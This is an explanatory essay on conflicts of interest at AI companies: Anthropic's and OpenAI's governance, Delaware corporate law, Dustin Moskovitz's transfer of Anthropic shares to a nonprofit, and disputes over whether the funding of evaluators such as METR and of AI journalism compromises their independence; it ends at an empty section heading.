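# Conflicts of interest at AI companies: investor shares moved into nonprofits, and board seats held by political donors

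## Who has conflicting interests at an AI company, and the ways to handle them

A conflict of interest arises when someone making a decision for an organisation has another interest that could sway the decision. It can exist even if the person has done nothing wrong and is unaware of it. Such conflicts are common at the companies that build the most capable AI systems, partly because much of their early money came from people who were also funding charities, research groups and political campaigns. Some large donors have also sat on the companies' boards.

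Most of the cases involve two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was started by seven co-founders in 2021 and listed its shares on the stock market in November 2026. Both now operate as for-profit companies with a stated public purpose, and both have unusual arrangements meant to keep investors' interests from determining what they do.

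### The early backers

Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype and has since given heavily to research on AI risk, led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Two large philanthropists also took part: Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who later moved his Anthropic shares into a nonprofit, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a major donor to US candidates, led the next round, which raised $580 million in 2022. Singh reports in *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains* that individuals dominated these rounds, some of them from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. FTX went bankrupt in 2022. Rajesh, in *Anthropic envisage une liste de fonds souverains pour acquérir la participation*,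 put FTX's stake in Anthropic at 7.84% in early 2024, when a judge had just allowed FTX to sell it. OpenAI started with donors, including Elon Musk, and took on investors only from 2019, when it set up a for-profit arm that capped their returns.

### Shares, votes and the board

A share normally carries both economic and voting rights. Economic rights are a claim on the company's value, through dividends and the proceeds of a sale. Voting rights give the holder a say in electing directors and in other shareholder decisions. A company can separate the two. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, describes Class N shares, which are held mainly by strategic business partners and have full economic rights but generally no vote. It also describes a single Class F share that gives the co-founders' joint company 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder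 matters but no economic rights.

Most US startups incorporate in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a board of directors, not the shareholders, manages the business or oversees those who do. Directors need not own shares. The company's charter can also let one class of shares elect its own directors, and then only that class can remove them without cause. In practice, a board hires and fires the chief executive, approves pay and budgets, and makes major strategic decisions, such as whether to sell the company. Investors in young companies want board seats because of these powers. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) explains that venture capital firms reduce the risk of their investments by insisting on a board seat.

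### Four kinds of conflict

The most obvious conflicts of interest come from personal financial gain. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 245 million shares, including certain stock options, for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the end of September 2026. At the offer price of $83 a share, they are worth roughly $20 billion, and a decision to hold back a product could cost him much of that. Companies can have conflicts too. According to Zinner (2026), *Anthropic After the IPO*, a newsletter article that cites the final prospectus and has a bot as co-author, Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers financing to help it pay, and bought about $1 billion of its stock on 20 November. Broadcom therefore has an interest in charging Anthropic high prices for equipment, even though it benefits as a shareholder when Anthropic's costs stay low.

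A person can also owe duties to two organisations. Someone who sits on an AI company's board may also run a foundation that owns shares in the company, or a firm that lends to it. They must serve both organisations, and a single decision may make that impossible, even if they have nothing to gain personally.

Family ties are easier to spot. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and board chair, is the chief executive's sister, and she sits on the board committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, normally requires independent directors for that work. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in The Standard, explains that she can serve because a trust elects most of Anthropic's board, which makes the company a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and exempts it.

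Political and ideological commitments are harder to classify. A director who has spent years funding one party's candidates, or who believes AI development should slow down, may judge the company's lobbying, government contracts or release dates in that light. This is not obviously a conflict of interest. Nearly everyone fit to be a director has political views, and a company with a mission presumably wants directors who believe in it, so a rule that disqualified people for their convictions would leave almost nobody to vote. The case for calling it a conflict is stronger when the conviction ties the director to an outside organisation. If a director funds a campaign group that lobbies on AI bills, that group gains or loses by how the director votes, much as a second employer would.

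### Which of these company law counts

Section 144 of Delaware's corporation law, which the state amended in March 2025, governs deals in which a director has a personal interest. In the text Counsel Stack reproduces, a "disinterested" director is not a party to the deal, has no material interest in it and has no material relationship with anyone who does. A material interest is a benefit or avoided loss that shareholders in general do not share and that would reasonably be expected to impair the director's objectivity. A "familial, financial, professional, employment, or other" relationship is material if it meets the same test of objectivity.

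Money, family and second posts therefore fall within the definitions, and the section expressly covers deals with any organisation in which a director is also a director, officer or part-owner. The definitions do not mention political views. The word "other" leaves some room, but only for a relationship with a person who has something at stake in the deal, so it does not cover a belief. Charitable gifts come closer to counting as a conflict. In *Cummings v. Eden*, a 2018 Delaware case, the court considered when a gift to a director's charity may compromise that director's independence from the giver (Morris James, 2018). A director who deliberately serves any cause instead of the company's interests breaches the duty of loyalty, but a plaintiff has to prove the intention, which is much harder than proving a shareholding or a family tie.

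The definition also excludes financial gains that all shareholders share. Amodei's $20 billion in stock rises and falls with everybody else's, so under section 144 it gives him no conflict when he chooses between a safer product and a more profitable one, but critics of AI companies worry most about that choice. Company law is designed to protect shareholders from directors who might cheat them, whereas most of the special arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI exist to deal with directors whose interests match the shareholders' too closely, at the public's expense.

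A deal that involves a conflict under section 144 can still go ahead safely. Outside the special rules for controlling shareholders, only one of these conditions must be met: a majority of the disinterested directors approve the deal knowing the facts, disinterested shareholders vote for it, or it is fair to the company and its shareholders.

### Directors' duties, ordinary and public-benefit

Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors of an ordinary company acted properly and leave most of their decisions alone. Faegre Drinker's *The Corporate Guide* explains that the presumption fails if most of the directors who approved a deal had an interest in it or were not independent of someone who did. The company then has to meet the much harder test of "entire fairness".

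Directors of an ordinary company may consider employees, customers or the public only so far as this serves the shareholders' financial interests. When control of the company is up for sale, they have a narrower duty, known as the Revlon duty after a 1986 case, to run a process reasonably designed to get the best price. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Twitter as an example in an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. According to Gadinis, Elon Musk's offer so far exceeded the valuation by Twitter's advisers that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong owner for a public forum.

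A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The form gives directors discretion that few people can challenge. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors owe no duty to the people affected or to the public benefit's intended recipients. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they must own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed and this is less, $2 million of its stock. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares. An investment fund could easily afford that, but a member of the public harmed by an AI system cannot sue over the balance without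 owning enough shares. The company must report to shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, using standards that its own board adopts.

Under the same subchapter, a director's ownership of the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict when the board balances profit against the public benefit, unless it would create one in an ordinary company. A board full of large shareholders can therefore make that decision and still count as disinterested.

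The first written court decision on directors' duties in a change of control at a public benefit corporation (PBC) came on 29 July 2026. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) describes the case. MPower Financing, which lends to international students, urgently needed cash to satisfy its creditors. Two of its lenders, which also owned about a quarter of its common stock, offered new money in a deal that would let them convert their old debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in the last funding round. Converting it would have raised their stake to about 85%. The two directors whom one of the lenders had placed on the board recused themselves because of their conflict. The other directors approved the outline of the deal, then referred it to a committee of three directors without conflicts, which looked for better offers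 and eventually accepted this one.

Other shareholders sued the committee and lost. The judge held that the best-price duty does not bind the directors of a public benefit corporation, and that the statute protects an informed and disinterested decision unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. The ruling gives little evidence of whether anyone at MPower weighed the students' interests. As Cooley points out, the plaintiffs had complained only that the committee had not searched hard enough for a better deal, so the company never had to show that it had balanced competing interests. The judge also left open whether courts might apply a milder form of close scrutiny to such sales in future.

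Some scholars doubt that a company's legal form matters much. Weiss argues in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that directors of ordinary companies already have wide discretion to put safety first if they can plausibly present it as good for shareholders in the long run, and that courts rarely second-guess them. That seems right for everyday decisions. It is less convincing for a sale, where directors facing a high offer can't appeal to the long run, and the MPower ruling does mark a real difference there.

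### Independent, or financially disinterested

A director is independent if they have none of the ties to the company that stock exchange rules list as disqualifying, such as recent employment there or a close relative among its executives. Nasdaq's list does not include owning shares, so an investor whose fortune depends on the share price can qualify as independent.

A financially disinterested person has no money at stake in the company. Anthropic uses the phrase for the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who elect a majority of its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* used it in 2023, and the 2026 prospectus still does. The phrase applies to the trustees, but not necessarily to the directors they choose. It also doesn't cover politics, so a trustee who owns no shares may still be a committed partisan.

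A director's independence has carried more legal weight in Delaware since 2025. If the board of a listed company finds a director independent under the exchange's rules, section 144 of the state's corporation law presumes that the director is disinterested in any deal he or she is not a party to. Only "substantial and particularized facts" can overturn that presumption, and the director's having been elected with the votes of someone who profits from the deal is not enough on its own. The Delaware Supreme Court has upheld the amended law, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*.

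Removing a person's financial stake is only a partial remedy. Weiss distinguishes conflict of interest from competence, because an outsider with nothing to gain may still know too little about the technology to catch a danger that an insider would see. Outsiders may also lack leverage, because investors, partners and staff control the money, computing power and knowledge that the company needs. OpenAI's board ran into this problem when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Nearly 670 of about 700 employees threatened to leave, according to Fan and Nguyen, and he returned within five days.

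### Holding shares for charity

An owner who wants to use shares for a charitable purpose has to choose who will hold them, and US law treats the possible holders very differently.

A private foundation is a charity funded mainly by one donor or family, who usually controls its board. In exchange, the tax code bars most dealings between the foundation and its insiders, requires the foundation to pay out about 5% of its investment assets a year, and generally limits the foundation and its insiders to a combined 20% of any one business's voting stock.

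A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor gives the shares irrevocably and can then only recommend grants. The charity owns the assets and can refuse a recommendation, though it seldom does. Federal law sets no minimum yearly payout for the account.

Social welfare organisations, or 501(c)(4)s, may lobby without limit and may take part in election campaigns as long as campaigning is not their main activity. Donors get no income tax deduction for their gifts. The foundation rules on payout and business holdings do not apply, so a 501(c)(4) suits a donor whose aims are political.

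A limited liability company (LLC) that the AI company owns is not a charity. It has no required payout, it can invest or lobby as well as give, and its owner can generally rewrite its rules. Anthropic has chosen company ownership for its Public Benefit Fund, which is to hold at least 5% of Anthropic's stock.

Moving shares into a nonprofit can end the owner's personal gain from them, but it may also give the owner a new duty to the nonprofit. A donor who gives stock to a foundation and continues to run that foundation is responsible for an endowment that grows when the AI company does well.

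### What each remedy can reach

Selling a stake ends a financial interest, but remedies that act on property don't resolve conflicts arising from family ties or political convictions. Recusal and disclosure can in principle address any kind of conflict. However, recusal depends on someone recognising the conflict in time, and it suits a single contract better than a commitment that bears on almost everything the board discusses.

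| Remedy | Conflict it can reach | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Sell the shares | Personal financial gain | Family ties, second posts, convictions |
| Give the shares away | Personal financial gain | A duty to the recipient, if the donor helps to run it |
| Give up the votes | Any kind, so far as it works through shareholder votes | The financial stake, and informal influence |
| Let people without shares choose directors | Shareholders' financial gain, when directors are chosen | The choosers' own convictions and other posts; any shares the directors hold |
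| Recuse | Any kind, one decision at a time | Conflicts that nobody recognises or that touch every decision |
| Disclose | Any kind, by warning others | The conflict itself |

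## Moving an investor's shares into a foundation: Dustin Moskovitz and Anthropic

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, bought shares in Anthropic in its first funding round in 2021. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, later moved the stake into a nonprofit so that any profit would go to charity.

Moskovitz's conflict of interest comes from his philanthropy, since he does not sit on Anthropic's board or make decisions for the company. He and his wife have donated more than $4 billion (Coacci, 2025, *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*), and AI safety is one of their main causes. Their money supports researchers and evaluators whose findings can help or hurt AI companies. If Moskovitz stood to make billions from Anthropic, he would have a financial reason to prefer grants that help it.

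Two organisations handle most of this giving. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* explains that the couple launched a foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011 to give away the Facebook fortune, and that Open Philanthropy began as its grantmaking arm. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and now works with other donors too.

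### What is known about the transfer

The main account comes from Forbes, as relayed in Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Forbes reported that the couple moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle, which it did not name, in early 2025. It estimated the stake's value at $500 million in November 2025 and later its size at up to 0.8% of Anthropic. Some writers date the transfer to November 2025, probably because they mistook the date of the estimate for the date of the transfer. Coacci, writing in Fortune that month, also gave the $500 million figure but did not date the transfer.

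Coacci writes that the vehicle is meant to reinvest the returns. Protos quotes Moskovitz as saying, "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit." Neither article gives the price the couple paid in 2021.

"Our foundation" most naturally means Good Ventures, but people use the word "foundation" loosely, and no public document confirms this reading. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, has written that the shares did not go to his organisation. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing reports $10.1 billion in assets and names hundreds of listed stocks, according to Protos, but it groups private equity and venture capital under general headings and does not name Anthropic. An unlisted stake would probably fall under one of those headings, so the omission is weak evidence that Good Ventures holds no stake. The filing may also predate the reported transfer.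 A foundation can file its return for a calendar year as late as the following November, so the latest return available in September 2026 may well have covered 2024.

Anthropic's prospectus does not name investors who own less than 5% and are not selling in the offering, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO: AMZN, GOOGL Take On Greater AI Risk-Reward*.

### How large the stake is

Forbes' two figures for the stake, $500 million and up to 0.8%, are hard to reconcile. Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025) gives Anthropic's valuation as $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $183 billion six months later. A 0.8% stake would have been worth $492 million at the first valuation and about $1.5 billion at the second. Either the $500 million figure was already out of date when Forbes published it in November 2025, or the stake is closer to 0.27% than to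 0.8%. The first explanation seems more likely because it fits the reported date of the transfer and Forbes' later estimate. But 0.8% is only an upper limit, so a smaller stake can't be ruled out.

The difference is now worth billions of dollars. Anthropic (2026) announced a funding round in May 2026 that valued it at $965 billion. Investors in that round paid $58.90 a share, adjusted for a later stock split, according to Financial Express' *How much will Anthropic's 7 co-founders each pocket*. A 0.8% stake would therefore be about 131 million shares. In November the company sold shares to the public at $83, and they opened at $111.50, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic’s $81 Billion IPO Is the Biggest Ever*. The table applies those prices to both readings. The lower row slightly overstates the stake's value because it ignores shares Anthropic issued after November 2025.

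| Size of the stake | At the May 2026 valuation | At the $83 offer price | At the $111.50 opening price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | $7.7 billion | $10.9 billion | $14.6 billion |
| 0.27% | $2.6 billion | $3.7 billion | $5.0 billion |

In a widely shared post on X, the Substack writer Kevin Bass claims that the Anthropic stock makes up most of Good Ventures' portfolio (Bass 2026). Protos reported the claim without checking it. The claim was probably premature. If the $10.1 billion in the tax filing consists entirely of other assets, and they have kept their value, a $7.7 billion stake would be 43% of the total. At the offer price, the stake would be 52%. If the stake is only 0.27% of Anthropic, it would be about a third of the total or less at every price in the table.

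### Giving away unlisted shares

Shares in an unlisted company are harder to give away than listed shares, because investors' contracts with startups commonly restrict transfers. The company usually has to agree to the transfer, and the company or other investors often have the right to buy the shares first. The terms on Moskovitz's shares are not public.

A donor who wants a tax deduction of more than $10,000 for unlisted stock also needs an independent appraisal, and the appraiser can't simply copy the price from the last funding round. Investors in Anthropic's May 2026 round, for example, bought preferred shares, which carry rights that ordinary shares lack. Financial Express therefore treats the $58.90 only as a guide to what the founders' shares were worth.

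The size of the deduction depends on who receives the shares and whether they are listed. When a donor gives a private foundation unlisted shares that have risen in value, US tax law generally limits the deduction to what the donor paid for them. If the shares are listed, the donor can usually deduct their full market value.

Suppose the couple paid $25 million for their stake, a figure invented for this example, and it was worth $500 million when they gave it away. If they gave it to a private foundation while Anthropic was unlisted, they could deduct $25 million, which would save them $9.25 million at the top federal income tax rate of 37%. A gift of listed shares worth the same amount would allow a deduction of $500 million and save them up to $185 million. They might not be able to use the whole deduction, because the deduction for such gifts to a private foundation can't exceed 20% of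 a donor's income in any year, and any excess expires after five more years. They would need $2.5 billion of income over six years to deduct the full $500 million.

Either gift would spare them capital gains tax, provided they had not already agreed to sell the shares. If they had sold the stake themselves, they would have owed about $113 million in federal tax on a gain of $475 million.

The couple could therefore have claimed a far larger deduction if they had waited for the listing to give this stake to a private foundation, instead of giving it in early 2025. They couldn't have known when Anthropic would go public or at what price, but if the recipient is a private foundation, the timing suggests that saving tax was not their main motive.

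After the gift, the foundation is the shareholder, and its board decides how to cast any votes. Tuna, Moskovitz's wife, chairs Good Ventures, so if the shares went there, she has a say in those votes. However, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (Wang, Kerber and Dastin, 2026) points out that Class A shareholders may have little practical influence because the co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes. Each Class A share has one vote, so a holder with 0.8% of the company would cast well under 1% of the total. If the foundation's shares are Class N, they generally carry no vote.

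Once the company is listed, the foundation can sell its shares, though it may have to wait until the end of a lock-up, a period in which existing shareholders have agreed not to sell. According to Asianet Newsable, Amazon must hold its Anthropic shares for six months to a year. A private foundation pays 1.39% tax on its net investment income, including gains, and calculates those gains from the donor's original purchase price. In the example, the foundation would pay about $6.6 million in tax on a $500 million sale, compared with the $113 million the couple would have paid.

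### The rules a private foundation must follow

Congress wrote the main restrictions on private foundations in 1969, largely to stop wealthy families from using charities to keep control of their businesses. They do much less to limit a foundation's small stake in a very large company.

The ban on self-dealing covers a foundation's major donors, its managers, their close relatives, and companies in which those people together hold more than 35% of the votes. It has exceptions, such as reasonable pay for necessary work, but paying a fair price is not one of them, so Moskovitz could not buy the shares back from his foundation even at twice the market price. The ban does not cover dealings with Anthropic, because the couple hold far less than 35% of its votes. Good Ventures could therefore buy more Anthropic stock, or fund a group that inspects Anthropic's models, without breaking the rule.

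The 20% limit on business holdings is even less likely to matter, because it doesn't apply if the foundation itself holds no more than 2% of the company's votes and value.

Another rule penalises investments so risky that they endanger the foundation's charitable work. It covers purchases but not gifts, so it would not force Good Ventures to sell donated Anthropic shares. State law is more relevant because it generally requires a charity's managers to invest prudently and to diversify unless they have a good reason not to. A board with half its endowment in one stock would need a very good reason for not diversifying.

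The 5% payout rule has the largest practical effect. A 0.8% stake at the May 2026 valuation is worth $7.72 billion, so the foundation would have to pay out $386 million a year for it. The foundation has until the end of the following year to spend each year's amount, but it must do so even if it can't sell the shares, so it may have to raise the money from other assets.

Good Ventures could probably meet its payout requirement even with the Anthropic shares. The required payout is about $505 million on the $10.1 billion in its latest available filing, and the couple gave away more than $600 million in 2025. Adding $7.72 billion of Anthropic stock would raise the requirement to about $890 million. That is well above the couple's 2025 giving, but Coefficient Giving, which also draws on other donors, was on track to give $2 billion in 2026, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley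 $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

The payout rule also ties the foundation's grants to Anthropic's share price. If the foundation holds 131 million shares, a $10 rise in the price adds $1.3 billion to its assets and about $65 million to the amount it must spend each year.

The rules would differ if the "nonprofit vehicle" is a donor-advised fund or a 501(c)(4) social welfare organisation. The table uses the invented $25 million purchase price and leaves out the yearly income limits on deductions.

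| | Private foundation | Donor-advised fund | 501(c)(4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction for the $500 million gift | $25 million | $500 million | None |
| Required payout on a $7.72 billion stake | $386 million a year | None | None |
| Can the donor buy the shares back? | No | Yes, at a fair price | Yes, at a fair price |
| Limit on holdings in one business | Generally 20%, including insiders' shares | Generally 20%, including insiders' shares | None |

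If the shares went to a 501(c)(4), the couple would have given up any deduction, but the organisation could hold the stock for decades without making a grant. It therefore matters which organisation received them.

### Whether the conflict is gone

The transfer does stop the couple from profiting personally if Anthropic's share price rises. They can't spend the proceeds on themselves or leave the shares to their heirs.

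How much the transfer changes depends on what they would otherwise have done with the money. In 2010 they signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by wealthy people to give away at least half of their fortunes, and Coacci writes that they aim to give as much as they can as fast as they can. Donors with that plan would have given away most of the Anthropic money anyway. Giving the shares away made the plan binding, which has some value because not everyone who signs the pledge keeps it. But if Moskovitz wanted Anthropic to prosper, it was probably so that he would have more money to give away, and he still has that reason after the transfer.

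The sums are large enough to influence a decision. If Good Ventures funded a group that campaigns for strict limits on AI development, and the campaign cut Anthropic's value by a tenth, the foundation could lose about $770 million at the May 2026 valuation. That is more than the stated minimum for the couple's giving in 2025. The foundation's directors also have a duty to look after its assets, so concern for Anthropic's share price, which would have been a private temptation before the transfer, is now part of their job.

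They can reasonably answer that a foundation exists to spend money on its mission, and that if its directors believe AI could cause a catastrophe, making it safer is worth far more than $770 million. The law allows this reasoning. But few grants involve such a clear choice. A director who doubts that a campaign will work can turn it down for sound reasons, and may not notice that the endowment has made those reasons more persuasive.

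The couple also keep much of their influence over the grants. Tuna chairs the foundation, and she and Moskovitz are among the founders of the grantmaker that advises it, according to Good Ventures' *TIME100 Philanthropy 2025*. In an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, Moskovitz wrote that he could not choose the community's norms, "but I can control whether I fuel it." He added that many people who worked at Open Philanthropy disagreed with him. The exchange, which was not about Anthropic, suggests that his view can decide where the money goes when he and the staff disagree.

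There is less evidence that the stake has changed any grants. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that Holly Elmore, the director of PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests." PauseAI US campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. Such a refusal is weak evidence, because funders reject many applicants and plenty of people who worry about AI think campaigning for a halt is a poor strategy. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and does not have the personal stakes that others in those disputes have. A better test would be to compare the couple's support for Anthropic's critics before and after the stake became so valuable.

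A fall in Anthropic's share price would create a different problem. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that if AI companies lose value, the money for examining them will shrink just as the case for examining them gets stronger. For Coefficient, this risk has so far been mostly hypothetical, since most of the roughly $7 billion it has given away came from Facebook money. The risk becomes more realistic if Anthropic shares do make up a third or a half of what Good Ventures owns.

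Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Donating shares does not remove that family tie, nor would Good Ventures selling all of its shares.

### Selling, blind trusts and other charities

Selling the shares would have cut the financial link completely, but it could have been costly. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold its Anthropic stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. Those shares would be worth roughly $37 billion at the offer price, according to Entrepreneur. If Moskovitz had sold in 2024, he would have given up most of his stake's current value.

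A better option is to give the shares to the foundation and have it sell them. The foundation would pay very little tax, all the proceeds would stay in charity, and its budget would no longer depend on Anthropic. This was difficult while the company was private, because buyers were harder to find and transfers often needed the company's consent. It becomes straightforward after the listing, once any lock-up ends. Good Ventures' decision then will be better evidence of how seriously the couple take the conflict than the original transfer was. If it keeps most of the shares by choice, its endowment will depend on the success of a company whose conduct its grants are supposed to improve.

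Politicians sometimes use a blind trust, in which an independent trustee manages the owner's assets and can sell them without telling the owner. This works reasonably well for a mixed portfolio of listed shares, because the owner gradually loses track of what it holds. A blind trust would have done little for Moskovitz's single large stake in an unlisted company, because he would have known that the trustee had few chances to sell, and the profit would still have been his. The idea could work better inside the foundation. Good Ventures could give an outside manager sole authority to vote and sell the Anthropic shares, and keep the people who decide on grants from knowing how many were left.

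The couple could also have given the shares to a charity that they don't control, such as a university or a community foundation. That would have removed both their profit and their power over the proceeds. They would also have had no interest in the share price, unless the charity happened to fund the same causes. The tax deduction can be larger too. In the example, giving the unlisted shares to a public charity would allow a deduction of up to $500 million instead of $25 million. But donors who think that AI safety is badly underfunded might reasonably want to keep their say in how the money is spent, even if that leaves more of a conflict of interest.

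Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer who led the funding round in which Moskovitz invested, kept his stake in private hands. In 2025 he told Äripäev, an Estonian business newspaper, that he held it through his investment company, Metaplanet, and that later funding rounds had diluted it considerably. Its size is not public. Tallinn has defended investing in AI companies and spending the proceeds on AI safety, arguing that prominent founders would easily raise the money elsewhere. Unlike Moskovitz and Tuna, he can still change his mind and keep the profit. As funders of AI safety, though, all three are in much the same position, because they have more to give when Anthropic does well.

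Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, avoided a later transfer by investing through a charity from the start. When OpenAI announced its for-profit arm in 2019, it named his charitable foundation among the investors. Hoffman was on OpenAI's board at the time. In this arrangement, the donor gives the foundation cash, which is deductible in full up to a yearly limit, and any gain on the shares belongs to the foundation. Because the foundation buys the shares itself, the rule against risky investments applies. The foundation's budget still depends partly on an AI company.

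Moskovitz and Tuna gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017, according to Coacci. Because this was an ordinary grant, they received no shares to dispose of, and their foundation gained nothing when OpenAI's value rose sharply.

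## Evaluators and journalists funded by a foundation that owns Anthropic shares

A foundation can own shares in a company and also fund the people who evaluate it. This possibility led to a public dispute about Anthropic in September 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. He gave the example of METR, a nonprofit that tests how capable AI systems are and whether their developers might lose control of them. Two days later, Bass alleged on X that METR could not judge Anthropic independently because METR's money came from a foundation whose wealth depended on Anthropic's shares.

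In addition to his allegations about METR, Bass said the same donors fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which supports reporting on AI in outlets such as Time and The Verge. He claimed that alarming articles create demand for evaluators and favourable regulation, that both help Anthropic, and that the rise in its share price then funds more articles and evaluators. He called for a congressional investigation. Protos reported that the post had drawn nearly 5 million views, but said it had not evaluated whether the claims were true.

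### From the shares to the grants

Bass's account holds only if Anthropic's shares enrich Good Ventures and Good Ventures' money reaches METR and Tarbell through Coefficient Giving. The evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others. Good Ventures' receipt of the shares, for example, is only an inference.

The tie between Good Ventures and Coefficient, formerly Open Philanthropy, is well documented, and Moskovitz is still Coefficient's biggest funder. Transformer reports that the 2025 reorganisation divided Coefficient's work into funds for separate causes, which other donors can join, and that Coefficient seeks donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year. Coefficient told Transformer that it had raised over $300 million from such donors in the last few years. That money was for global health and wellbeing, so it is weak evidence about how much the AI safety work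 still relies on Good Ventures.

Coefficient and Good Ventures are legally separate. Coefficient's staff can investigate a group and recommend a grant, but only Good Ventures' board can commit the foundation's money.

Coefficient has also funded Tarbell directly. Protos found two awards, totaling $3.7 million, in Coefficient's grant archive. Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient supplied most of its funding as of 2025, and says donors have no control over its reporting.

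METR's link is the weakest. Its public list of supporters includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) points to two indirect funding links. Open Philanthropy funded the Alignment Research Center, which METR was part of until 2023. More recently, Gyges claims, METR received $10 million from a Coefficient-funded programme at RAND, a policy research institute. Gyges suspects that Coefficient always meant the money for METR but admits that he can't prove it.

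| Link | Evidence | Who legally decides |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna gave their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit | Documented | The couple, who owned them |
| The nonprofit is Good Ventures | Inferred | Its board, on whether to keep or sell the shares |
| Good Ventures pays for grants that Coefficient recommends | Documented | Good Ventures' board |
| Coefficient funds Tarbell | Documented | The body that pays the grant; Tarbell says it alone controls its reporting |
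| Coefficient's money reaches METR | Disputed, and indirect if true | RAND, for the alleged $10 million |

Moskovitz replied that he gets no personal benefit from the shares, and Alexander Berger replied that they did not go to Coefficient. Both replies can be true without settling the matter, because Bass's complaint is about what the foundation gains and whom it pays.

Bass's claim that all these groups depend on the same Anthropic money is weaker, since most of Coefficient's past grants came from Facebook money. The Anthropic shares could still have affected earlier grants, because a foundation that expects to be much richer can afford to spend more now.

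### Who pays METR

METR lists more than a dozen supporters but not how much each gave. They include the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the UK government's AI Security Institute and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street. METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, which pools money from several donors. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the project raised about $38 million for joint work with RAND, and METR's share was about $17 million.

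METR has grown quickly since then. In August 2026 it announced in its *Updates* that it had received commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. Protos doubled this to get an annual figure of $142 million, which is probably too high, because donors often spread a commitment over several years and METR may not raise that much every six months. If the alleged $10 million from RAND is part of the $71 million, it makes up about 14%, and losing it would hurt METR but not force it to close.

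The foundation has more at stake than METR does. A 1% fall in Anthropic's value in May 2026 would have cost the foundation about $77 million, based on Forbes' upper estimate of its shares. That is more than METR raised from all its donors in those six months.

Two of METR's acknowledged supporters have a more direct connection to Anthropic than the one Bass describes. Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly helps distribute Jaan Tallinn's money. Both men were early investors in Anthropic, so an inquiry into METR's donors that covered only Moskovitz would miss these connections. The investments don't show that either man's gifts came from Anthropic profits, or that he asked METR for anything.

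METR takes no money from AI companies and, according to its *Featured Research*, is not paid for assessing their risks. It also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, according to its *Why donate?*. An earlier rule was less strict. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum (as elizabethbarnes) that METR was open to gifts from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding.

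The stricter rule may still not cover employee gifts that pass through another funder. Transformer expects Longview Philanthropy and the Astralis Foundation to benefit from Anthropic employees' giving, and both already support METR. If an employee gave to Longview and its staff then chose to fund METR, the grant to METR would not obviously be "at the direction of" the employee. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the same forum, describes the broader worry that an AI company's employees could become the main funders of the groups meant to oversee the company.

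METR does accept free access to AI models, including large numbers of tokens, the units in which companies charge for using them. Gyges argues that METR is therefore not fully independent, because tokens are the companies' main product and the ones METR receives would cost millions of dollars. That seems right, but OpenAI, xAI and others also provide tokens, so the free access gives METR a reason to stay on good terms with all of them and does not point to a bias towards Anthropic in particular.

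Outsiders can't check everything about METR's funding and its relations with AI companies. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a policy that sorts this and other information into six levels of secrecy. Some of it is public, but METR need not disclose a donor's name or the size of a gift.

### Would bias show in the findings?

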